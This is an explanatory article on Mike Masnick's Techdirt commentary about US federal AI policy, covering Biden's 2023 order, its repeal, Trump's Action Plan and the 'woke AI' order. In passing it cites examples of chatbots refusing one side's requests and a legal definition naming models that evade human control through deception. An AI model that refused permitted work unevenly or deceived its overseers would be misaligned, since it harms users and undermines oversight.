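# Mike Masnick on US federal AI policy: the Biden order, its repeal, and Trump's AI plans

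## Who Mike Masnick is and which federal measures he judged

Mike Masnick is the founder and editor of Techdirt, a blog that has covered technology law and policy since the late 1990s. Between July 2025 and August 2026, he wrote several articles there about the White House and artificial intelligence, comparing Donald Trump's policies with those he had inherited from Joe Biden and scrapped. Masnick has a low opinion of both sets of policies but considers Trump's worse, partly because he finds them careless and partly because of who he thinks ends up controlling the technology.

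### Masnick and his outlook

He writes about free speech, copyright, competition and open technology. He coined the phrase "Streisand effect" for the way an attempt to suppress information draws attention to it. During the 2012 debate over SOPA, a copyright bill, Techdirt was the most linked-to media source, according to a Harvard study Masnick cites on his personal website. FIRE introduced him on its *So to Speak* podcast as the author of nearly 50,000 posts. He also founded the Copia Institute, a Silicon Valley think tank.

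Masnick's 2019 paper "Protocols, Not Platforms" is the work most relevant to his view of AI. In it, he argued that social media should run on protocols, shared technical standards that anyone can build on, as with email, rather than on services owned by single companies. Jack Dorsey, the founder of Twitter, cited the paper as an inspiration for the project that became Bluesky, a decentralised social network. Bluesky appointed Masnick to its board in August 2024 (The Desk, *Bluesky appoints Mike Masnick to board of directors*, 2024).

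In a January 2026 Techdirt article, Masnick explained what the protocol underneath Bluesky does for its users. Each person's posts, contacts and identity sit in a personal repository, which they can keep with Bluesky, with a paid host or on their own server. If the host turns bad, they can move everything elsewhere, and their followers need not notice. Masnick argues that a company can get away with treating its users badly when they would lose their contacts by leaving, and that the protocol lets them leave without that loss. He complains that people have come to think their only option is to "beg billionaires or the government to fix things". He suggests that people build the tools themselves, and reports having made three with this protocol although he is not a professional programmer.

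A month earlier he had helped write the Resonant Computing Manifesto, which he introduced in Techdirt's *Bring Back Innovation That Empowers, Rather Than Extracts*. Its five principles are that people should be the stewards of their own data, software should work only for its user, no single entity should control a digital space, tools should adapt to the individual, and technology should help people cooperate. Masnick thinks loyalty to the user is particularly important with AI tools, which he says "shouldn't have dual loyalty to you and to a giant company".

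Because of this outlook, he defends open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. His longest defence of them, published on Techdirt in late July 2026, is a reply to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Anthropic builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and had not signed an industry letter, organised by Nvidia, in favour of open weights. Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight models, but he wanted the government to crack down on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and to require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, including Anthropic's own.

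Masnick answered that once the tests existed, the crackdown would add nothing to safety and would only hurt cheaper competitors, since a test catches a dangerous ability however the model acquired it. He skipped over the reason Amodei gave, which safety tests do not address. Amodei said that distillation lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the American frontier despite limits on the chips they can buy.

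He was also wary of the tests. He wrote that safety testing is "obviously important", but that as a legal duty it can turn into box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. He often expresses this worry with the phrase "regulatory moat", meaning a rule that protects established companies because newcomers find it harder to meet. Amodei doubted that open weights help defenders more than attackers. Masnick replied by pointing to the history of open-source software, where public scrutiny gets flaws patched sooner. The analogy is limited, because developers can patch a program but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

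Masnick sits on the board of Bluesky, an interest he discloses. When readers of the manifesto asked him how to build what it described, he pointed them to Bluesky's protocol. His seat makes him an advocate of open systems as well as a commentator on them, but it does not align him with any one AI company, because Bluesky does not compete with the frontier developers. He is also a polemicist who routinely calls Trump's politics fascist, and his claims about motives deserve more caution than his claims about what a measure does. Still, he found good ideas in Trump's 2025 plan and admitted that he had expected much worse.

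### What an executive order can do

Several of the measures he has judged are executive orders, which are a president's written instructions to federal agencies. A president can use them to tell officials what to buy, what to study, whom to sue and how to use powers Congress has already granted. He cannot use them to impose a new duty on a company or strike down a state law unless a statute gives him that power. A later president can revoke them alone.

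Masnick put the point more bluntly in December 2025, after several large news outlets reported that Trump had blocked the states from passing AI laws. Executive orders "aren't laws. They're memos", he wrote in Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal*, adding that only Congress can override a state. He is right about the states. Even according to the order itself, the administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard.

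Some executive orders have more legal force than the word "memos" suggests. Biden's 2023 order on AI relied in part on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute. Platformer explained in *Biden seeks to rein in AI* that this gave the order the force of law while it stood, and that a company that ignored its duties under the order risked legal trouble. Critics dispute whether the statute reaches that far. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a congressional subcommittee that Biden had turned a law for encouraging production into a tool for curtailing innovation. Twenty state attorneys general made a similar complaint to the Commerce Department.

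A president can also put considerable pressure on states without such a statute, as Trump did with his December 2025 order. The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The Commerce Department had 90 days to write conditions under which states with "onerous" AI laws lose part of their money from BEAD, a federal broadband programme. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, also had 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

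Masnick describes the funding condition as extortion and the instruction to the commission as an improper use of its power. He is less careful about the lawsuits when he objects that the Justice Department cannot challenge a law just because it goes against an executive order. The order uses policy only to choose which laws to challenge. The legal grounds it lists, including the constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate commerce, would exist without the order, and judges remain free to reject them.

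His better argument is that if judges find that a state AI law unlawfully regulates interstate commerce, then almost every state law about the internet very likely does too, from age checks to rules on content moderation, whichever party passed it. He writes that courts have hesitated to rule this way because it would wipe out so much. Masnick would not regret losing most of those laws, and he "mostly" agrees with the administration's wish for one federal rule in place of fifty, but he objects to its attempt to get there without Congress.

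### The measures in order

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (the Biden order).
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the Biden order on the first day of his second term.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In it he also commissions a national plan, as Brookings noted in *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025).
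- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes that plan, "Winning the Race" (the AI Action Plan). On the same day Trump signs "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (the woke AI order), which sets conditions for the language models that agencies buy.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs the order against state AI laws.
- 20 March 2026: The White House releases a list of legislative priorities for Congress in seven areas, among them child safety and the overriding of state laws. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, found it short on details.
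- 2 June 2026: Trump signs an order on cybersecurity and AI (the June 2026 order), which sets up what the White House describes as voluntary testing of frontier models. A planned signing in May had fallen through about three hours before the ceremony, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026).
- Early August 2026: Officials brief leading AI companies on a scheme for reviewing new models before release (the August 2026 framework), which the White House does not plan to publish. Smaller developers objected to the secrecy, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.
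- 29 September 2026: Trump signs "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", an order about terminology.

Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day in office, though accounts differ on which January order did so. Platformer, in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, dates the revocation to the first day and the replacement order to three days later, and Masnick also writes of "Day 1". A guest writer on Techdirt confuses the two orders and says Trump revoked Biden's three days into the term. A client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025), lists the January revocation and then a June 2025 order "amending and superseding" Biden's order on AI, although by June there was no such order left to amend.

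The September 2026 order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Technology executives signed a separate accord alongside the order. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

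### Which articles are his

Techdirt has several writers and runs guest articles, so an article there is not necessarily Masnick's opinion. Most of his writing on White House AI policy is in six articles. The first, Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Incredibly Stupid* from July 2025, covers the AI Action Plan and the woke AI order. The article on state laws followed in December.

The other four pieces are from 2026. In May, he responded to reports that the administration was planning a government review of new models, in Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026). In June, Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* discussed the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had given Biden's AI policy as a reason for supporting Trump. The defence of open-weight models followed in late July, and on 6 August he wrote about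 the unpublished framework in Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026). All six pieces were published after the Biden order ended and before the September order, which they therefore don't cover. He was writing about the Biden order in hindsight, when he could compare it with its successors, so the pieces don't show what he thought of it in 2023.

Three other Techdirt articles on the same measures are easy to mistake for Masnick's. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote *Trump's Two-Faced AI Policy*, which misdates the revocation. Tori Noble and Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, wrote *President Trump's War On "Woke AI" Is A Civil Liberties Nightmare*, which first ran on the foundation's own blog. Eli Lehrer, the president of the R Street Institute, wrote the third, which contrasts Ukraine's open sharing of military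 technology with the June 2026 order.

Masnick's guests do not always agree with him. Jung objects to the AI Action Plan's talk of "objective truth", arguing that the First Amendment bars the government from deciding what is true. Masnick thought the woke AI order was stupid but probably constitutional.

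## Biden's 2023 order and its repeal

The order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023 gave instructions mostly to federal agencies, on subjects ranging from civil rights and workers' interests to biological weapons. After a day's reading, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On the Executive Order* that it "mostly demands a lot of reports", nearly all of them from inside the government. Section 4.2 also required reports from private companies.

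### The reporting requirement

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring information from AI developers, "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, which critics accused him of stretching. Congress wrote the act so that the country could get what it needs for its defence, and Biden treated test results and security measures as a way of checking that the supply of AI was dependable.

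The duty applied to any company developing a "potential dual-use foundation model" or showing an intent to develop one, so it could begin before training started. Biden defined such a model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and usable for many purposes, that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It might, for example, evade human control through deception, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or help non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards that stopped users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

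These companies had to tell the government, on a continuing basis, about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about the findings.

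NIST, the federal standards agency, had 270 days to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. During that period, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. Section 4.2 required companies to disclose information but did not require them to get permission to train or release a model.

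Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. For the cloud rules, he relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet. Biden therefore told the Commerce secretary to set technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date, and he supplied interim ones. These covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also covered any cluster of machines in one data centre that had fast enough connections between them and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations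 a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days.

Developers can estimate the computing power a training run needs by multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the number of training tokens, which are the fragments of text a model learns from. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes a prediction, and four more when the training process corrects it. For a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

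6 × 10¹² × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁵

That is just below the threshold. Doubling the parameters to two trillion and training on the same text gives 1.8 × 10²⁶, so the developer has to report.

Few companies were near this threshold. Meta said that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model when it came out in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than two-fifths of the threshold. Mowshowitz described the duties as "very mild reporting requirements" for a few giant companies in his companion post *Reactions to the Executive Order*. The requirements would have applied to more companies as training runs grew, unless the Commerce secretary raised the threshold.

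### The testing agreements

The government could also test some models itself, but under a separate, voluntary arrangement with companies. The administration announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST the week Biden signed the order. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It could test the models and suggest improvements, but it had no power to block their release.

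In Techdirt, Masnick gives one example of the results, a report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that he says came out a few months after the model did. He seems to have confused two versions. The institute's report, published on 19 November 2024, covered an upgraded Sonnet that Anthropic had released four weeks earlier. The institute had tested the upgraded model before its release, as the agreement intended.

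### Masnick's verdicts, 2025 to 2026

No 2023 article by Masnick about the order has come to light. His year-end message that December, Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023), criticized a manifesto by Marc Andreessen. His earliest known verdict is in his July 2025 Techdirt review of Trump's AI Action Plan, which mentions "Biden's misguided plan" in passing. He called Biden's approach "deeply flawed" and said that Trump's was too, in "different and possibly more damaging ways", but he did not say what the flaws in Biden's were. He was also relieved that Trump had not proposed mandatory licensing, though section 4.2 of Biden's order had not contained that either.

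Masnick's criticism had softened by May 2026, when he described Biden's approach in Techdirt as "incredibly light touch" and the product of many months of negotiation between AI's supporters and its sceptics. He called it "kinda meh" and would have preferred a different approach, but he thought it "hardly ruinous". In mid-June, in Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026), he called the order "very mild". In August he wrote in Techdirt that the Biden administration had worked out its plan in a "thoughtful and careful manner".

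These verdicts are compatible, because "misguided" judges the plan's purpose, while "thoughtful and careful" describes how officials went about it. Masnick also kept his objections, writing at the end of June 2026 that Biden's team had made some technology policy decisions he "strongly disagreed with", though he didn't list them.

The biggest change was in what Masnick compared Biden's order with. In 2025 it was a plan that required little of AI developers. In 2026 it was a government review of new models, possibly run by intelligence agencies, and almost any reporting rule looks mild next to that. But this doesn't explain everything, because "deeply flawed" is a strong phrase for a policy he later called "not really a huge deal". He never said what the flaws were, so it is hard to tell whether he had changed his mind about them or just stopped caring.

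### Was Biden's policy voluntary?

Masnick's account of the policy itself has a larger gap. In May 2026 he described it in Techdirt as a voluntary programme in which "tech standards nerds" reviewed models "with no further enforcement mechanisms". This fairly describes the testing agreements. But he leaves out section 4.2, under which the Commerce secretary "shall require" companies to report, though his words about voluntary testing link to the text of the order.

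Early commentators on the order noted that part of it was compulsory. Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start* said it went beyond the administration's earlier voluntary agreements with AI companies. The journalism review CJR wrote that Biden wanted to put "some bite" behind the voluntary rules from earlier in 2023. In January 2024, Dougall and Ostrowski wrote in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* that large developers now had to share their safety tests.

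Biden's policy had one compulsory element and one voluntary one. By omitting the compulsory reports, Masnick makes the policy look purely voluntary and exaggerates the contrast with Trump. Mentioning them would have weakened his argument little, because a company could meet its duties under section 4.2 and still release its model whenever it liked, which it could not do under a system where officials approve or reject models.

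He is also imprecise about dates. In August 2026 he wrote in Techdirt that Trump's scheme, in which AI companies hand over their top models for an initial review, was "more or less the exact same plan" that Biden's officials had worked out in 2023, and he again linked to the order. But section 4.2 of the order covered information about models and did not require companies to hand over the models themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hand over theirs in August 2024.

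The earlier date is partly defensible because Biden did start preparing for model testing in 2023. Besides the guidance on red-team tests, he told NIST to help provide places to run them and the Energy Department to build tools for checking whether models could assist with nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Masnick's own May article gives the correct sequence, with a push for testing first and the agreements coming "eventually."

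### The case against the order

The accusation that the order would entrench big companies began almost at once. In the week of the signing, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive and a board partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*. He called the order "premature and pessimistic", a political answer to technical problems that nobody yet understood. He also called it "a clear case of regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies had shaped the rules to suit themselves.

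On 3 November 2023 a group of academics, investors and heads of AI startups sent Biden an open letter raising similar concerns. *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2024), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, reports that they asked for rules that would leave room for open-source AI to develop.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objected to the order's breadth, calling it an "everything-and-the-kitchen-sink approach" that was very ambitious and "potentially overzealous". A lawyer at Foley quoted Thierer's remark but thought the order was far from actual regulation, comparing it to a study group set up to form a committee. In March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI". One witness was Chilson (2024), a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, whose testimony was titled *Government Overreach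 in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*.

Techdirt quotes at length from the July 2024 podcast in which Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz explained their support for Trump. Andreessen read out the promise in Trump's platform to repeal the "dangerous executive order". Horowitz complained that the White House was sure it knew how AI would develop. He said officials had decided that startups would not matter and that only a few companies would be able to build large models, and that they seemed never to have heard of distillation. He thought governments should regulate problems when they appear. He compared acting on a guess about future AI to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour and that nobody can control. Meanwhile, he said, people would lose useful things that already existed, such as AI tutors for children.

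Masnick replied that the premise was false because Biden outlawed nothing. He wrote in Techdirt that the order never got "remotely close" to banning a whole model. He also defended the complexity that Horowitz disliked, because he thought the issues really are complex. He added that the two investors went quiet in June 2026, when Trump's officials did restrict powerful models, which he took as a sign that policy had never been their real concern.

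He is right about the car analogy. Section 4.2 did not require anyone to withdraw a tutor or any other product, and a startup with a small model had nothing to report. The threshold is also the best answer to Sinofsky. A reporting rule that applies only to the largest training runs burdens the leading companies and spares newcomers, so it does little to protect those companies from competition.

The critics had better grounds for worrying about what would come next. In section 4.4, Biden asked the Homeland Security secretary for recommendations on "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Open-weight models reach their users through publication, so their developers had some reason to be nervous. The Commerce secretary could also lower the reporting threshold without asking Congress. These fears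 had not come true by the time of the repeal. In July 2024, a Commerce Department report that Biden had ordered advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. Still, Masnick's point that the order was mild does not fully answer the worry about where it might lead.

Masnick's most dramatic evidence of the investors' alarm is also his least well sourced. He writes in Techdirt that, according to Andreessen, Biden's approach "would impose tyranny" worse than any the last century's communists and fascists had dreamed of. He gives no date or link for the remark, and his quotation omits the subject of the sentence. The original has not been found, so it is unclear when Andreessen made the remark and whether he was talking about Biden's order, some other proposal or AI regulation in general.

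### What the repeal ended

When Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the reporting requirement lost its basis. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the requirement permanent, with reports due every quarter, but had not finished it. Agencies also no longer had to complete any work still due under Biden's deadlines.

The repeal did not automatically undo work that agencies had already completed. In his replacement order three days later, Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his new policy. NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI, published in July 2024 on Biden's instructions, stayed available.

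The AI Safety Institute also survived. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept it within NIST as the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the order, and both companies continued to work with the institute. Masnick therefore misdescribes the repeal when he writes in Techdirt that Trump revoked "Biden's policy on AI safety reviews" on his first day. Trump ended the compulsory reports, which Masnick does not mention, but the voluntary reviews continued.

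## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the order against "woke AI"

Six months after Trump revoked the Biden order, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which lists recommendations to federal agencies under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Trump acted on one of the recommendations the same day by signing the order against "woke AI."

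Masnick reviewed the plan and the order in Techdirt two days later. He sorted their contents into the good, the bad and the incredibly stupid, and concluded that "the net effect is probably negative". Almost everything he put in the bad and incredibly stupid groups concerns the woke AI order, so his verdict on the whole plan depends heavily on whether he is right about that order.

### What Masnick liked

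Masnick agreed with the administration that having fifty state approaches to AI is "genuinely problematic for innovation". In the plan, the White House objects more to burdensome state rules than to differences between states' rules. It recommends that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding, and limit that funding if the rules might make it less effective. It also says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". Georgetown Law pointed out that this phrase is entirely open to interpretation.

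Masnick did not mention the funding recommendation in July, but in Techdirt in December he condemned a similar threat to states' broadband money. The White House published a proposal for Congress the following March. *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) found that five of the proposal's seven parts called for new federal action.

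Masnick called the plan's support for open-weight models "smart policy", because they keep people from being locked in to the big technology platforms. The measures behind that support are modest. The White House wants a financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics don't have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies. It also wants to expand a research computing programme and encourage small businesses to adopt open models. Developers can still keep their weights private.

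Zvi Mowshowitz, who had called the Biden order's duties very mild, questioned the last of these measures in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*. He thinks most small businesses would be better off with closed models because they perform better, and that steering businesses towards open models might lead them to Chinese developers. This argument would probably not persuade Masnick, who cares more about who controls a model than how well it performs.

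Masnick was also glad that the administration had not proposed mandatory licensing, which would require developers to get the government's permission to build or release a model. He wrote that licensing "would do real damage" but did not explain how, though his worry about regulatory moats suggests a reason.

The plan left out copyright, but Trump raised it in a speech. He said AI companies could not be expected to pay for everything their models learn from, and that China does not pay. Masnick partly agreed, because he thinks training should generally count as fair use, but he rejected China as an example to follow and wanted the government to look for other ways to support creators.

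### How the woke AI order works

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) binds the heads of federal agencies. They may buy only large language models developed in accordance with two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
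- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Trump cited examples of what he wanted to stop, including an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its pictures, and another that refused to make images celebrating white people but made them celebrating other races. He also wrote that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models in the private market, and the order places no duties on companies that sell nothing to the government.

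Agencies apply the principles through their contracts. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. But Trump also told the budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's openness requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Mowshowitz concluded that compliance was "really easy" and expected no change in what agencies bought.

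The budget office had 120 days to write its guidance and took three weeks longer. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to ask every vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises such things as training, risks and test scores;
- tutorials or other help for users;
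- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance, for instance about a public chatbot, can also ask about system prompts, content filters and tests for political bias. It can ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. Vought set no threshold for compliance, leaving agencies to decide whether a model complies, and told them to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

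He exempted national security systems but encouraged the agencies that run them to follow the guidance. He dropped the words "such as DEI" when he restated the neutrality principle. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Digital Policy Alert lists the guidance as in force since that date. The guidance will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

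In Techdirt, Masnick imagined a "poor bureaucrat" having to work out how much historical accuracy a model needs when someone asks about the Civil War. The process in Vought's guidance is less absurd than he predicted. Officials mostly collect documents, many of which large developers write anyway. They still have to make a judgement at the end, but they can buy a model without grading its account of the Civil War.

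### Can a model be neutral?

Masnick's main objection is that the order demands unbiased AI, which cannot exist. A model reflects the biases in its training data and the choices of its developers, so every model embeds some values. He wrote in Techdirt that a call for unbiased AI really means "bias it the way I think it should be biased".

He is right that no model is perfectly neutral, but some are more even-handed than others, and some kinds of unfairness are easy to detect. Suppose an official asks a model for a speech in favour of a tax cut and then for one against it. If the model writes the first and refuses the second, the official can see the unfairness without having to define perfect neutrality. Vought mentions such tests, in which a vendor runs pairs of prompts on political topics. Trump's complaint about the model that would not celebrate white people is also about unequal treatment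 of similar requests.

These tests cannot settle everything, because somebody has to decide which requests are similar enough to compare, and equal treatment is a mistake when the evidence strongly favors one side. For example, a model should not defend a flat earth as readily as a round one. In such cases officials have to rely on the truth-seeking principle, which gives them some say over what is true.

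Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) gives an example of how that could go wrong. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among five recent presidents on antisemitism. He said the answers seemed to disregard "objective historical facts", although such a ranking is partly opinion. Bailey was not applying Trump's order, but a federal official could reason the same way.

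Masnick also overlooks the word "intentionally" in the neutrality principle. He wrote that singling out DEI showed "zero understanding of how AI actually works", since models absorb bias from their data. But that part of the principle covers only judgements that developers add on purpose. Mowshowitz noticed that this might disappoint the White House. He thinks models trained on the internet tend to be centre-left and modestly libertarian without anyone steering them, so a ban on steering would leave them that way.

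Noble and Walsh, whose Electronic Frontier Foundation article Techdirt republished, worry about what else models learn from their data. They report that 80% of the prison inmates in pictures made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had darker skin, although people of colour are less than half of the US prison population. A developer who corrects this makes the model more accurate, but an official might call the correction ideological. The order does not cover image generators, but Noble and Walsh say that language models also recommend harsher sentences for people of colour. Officials at an agency could therefore decide that the order's truth-seeking requirement calls for a correction that its neutrality requirement forbids.

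Masnick's case is stronger against this standard than against neutrality in general. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the Washington Post in an article reprinted by Jewish World Review that the order rules out some left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. Trump's list of suspect concepts includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are subjects of academic research as well as political slogans. Vought's milder wording helps, but the order still contains the list.

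Masnick would rather have more open models that users can adjust themselves, and he feared the order would make it harder for agencies to use them. But Vought exempted models that agencies get under a free, open-source licence from the contract requirements, and asked agencies only to check them before use.

Adjustable models are a good answer for individuals, who can choose the bias they prefer, but they are less help to a public agency. If an agency puts a chatbot on its website, visitors have to accept the settings its staff choose, so people will still argue about what counts as a fair answer.

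### Buying models and influencing the market

Masnick thought the order was probably constitutional. He relied on *United States v. American Library Association*, a 2003 case in which the Supreme Court allowed Congress to make libraries filter obscene images if they took federal money for internet access. He read the case as letting the government put some content-based conditions on how people use its funds. He added in Techdirt that the order would have more clearly violated the First Amendment if Trump had gone further in forcing AI systems to reflect his views. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein also found the order "likely constitutional", in an article quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*. He thought its two principles were reasonable, if imperfectly stated.

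In one way, the government has a stronger position here than in the library case, because it is buying a tool for its own work. A tax agency can surely insist that its chatbot explain tax law the way the agency does.

Noble and Walsh accept that the government may buy only services that reflect its views, but they argue in Techdirt that it may not use its buying power to influence what everyone else can get. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2013, when it struck down a rule that groups taking federal money to fight AIDS had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule reached beyond the programme the government was paying for. By the same logic, an agency can ask for a model with special instructions for its own staff, but it would have a much weaker case for refusing to buy until the company changed the chatbot it sells to the public.

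This distinction is hard to apply to AI because a company often sells the same model to everyone. Masnick thought companies would have to make "MAGA-compliant" versions for the government or give up federal contracts. They could also change the model for all their customers, which is what Noble and Walsh fear. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) reported that the order could affect the whole industry because the government buys so much. The Brennan Center (2025) predicted that the order would promote censorship and degrade access to information online.

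Some of the order's supporters wanted it to have wide effects. Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist who helped officials define the problem, wrote in City Journal that it "creates powerful incentives for developers" to build unbiased models. At the signing, Trump encouraged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

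Still, the incentive doesn't compel vendors to do anything, and they can meet the terms by disclosing documents or adjusting only the government's version. Masnick has the stronger legal argument based on the text of the order. Brookings calls the policy a violation of the First Amendment, but its best point is that developers have to guess what "ideological bias" means. That vagueness would matter most if officials used it to punish companies they disliked. Jain also thought the risk of a First Amendment challenge depended on how the administration carried out the order.

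The December 2025 order went beyond the government's own purchases by giving the Federal Trade Commission an instruction about overriding state AI laws. LawAI presumes that the targeted laws include Colorado's AI Act and others against algorithmic discrimination. The government's freedom to choose what it buys cannot justify this instruction, because it concerns what states may require of developers.

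Masnick sounded less relaxed by May 2026. He wrote in Techdirt that much of Trump's plan was about stopping "woke" AI from existing, "which sure sounds like a suppression of speech". He made the remark in passing and did not withdraw his legal opinion. He also exaggerated the order's reach, since it limits what agencies buy and does not stop anyone from making a "woke" model.

But Masnick raised a new concern in the same article, writing that the administration had declared Anthropic woke and tried to destroy it after the company refused to let the Defense Department use its tools for mass surveillance of Americans. If he is right about the motive, officials were using the label in a dispute over how a customer may use a model, which is unrelated to whether its answers are neutral. Trying to destroy a company for refusing would also go far beyond declining to buy from it.

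### What the review leaves out

The plan has thirty headings, and Masnick's review covers the first three, on regulation, free speech and open models. Under later headings, the White House calls for research into AI interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs), control and robustness. It also wants better ways to evaluate models, stronger cybersecurity and plans for responding to AI incidents.

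According to Mowshowitz's summary, the plan would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) lead tests of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the models' developers. It also recommends security and screening requirements for federally funded laboratories, and that companies that make genetic material to order share data to spot malicious customers.

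These provisions make it hard to describe the plan simply as deregulation at the expense of safety. They also complicate Masnick's later claim that Trump's officials tore up Biden's AI work and then rushed to recreate it, because the White House had already recommended government tests of frontier models in July 2025.

In *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, Public Knowledge accused the administration of giving technology companies "free rein" but welcomed the continued work on evaluation, interpretability and control. ARI, an AI policy group, thought many of the plan's provisions were part of an emerging bipartisan consensus, but warned that the rules on state funding and "objective" models could deepen partisan divisions.

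Mowshowitz reviewed the whole plan and judged it "net helpful". Like Masnick, he had expected something worse and disliked the rhetoric, but he tried to set it aside and judge the proposals. He also worries about AI causing a catastrophe, so he gives a lot of weight to research on control and tests for dangerous abilities. Masnick cares most about speech and who controls the technology, so the woke AI order matters more to him.

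Mowshowitz shared some of that concern. He feared that the demand for unbiased models might repeat what he saw as Biden's mistake "only in reverse". He worried much less after reading the order's disclosure clause, which Masnick does not mention. R Street praised the plan's light touch but warned that the order could "counter much of the good" the administration hoped to do.

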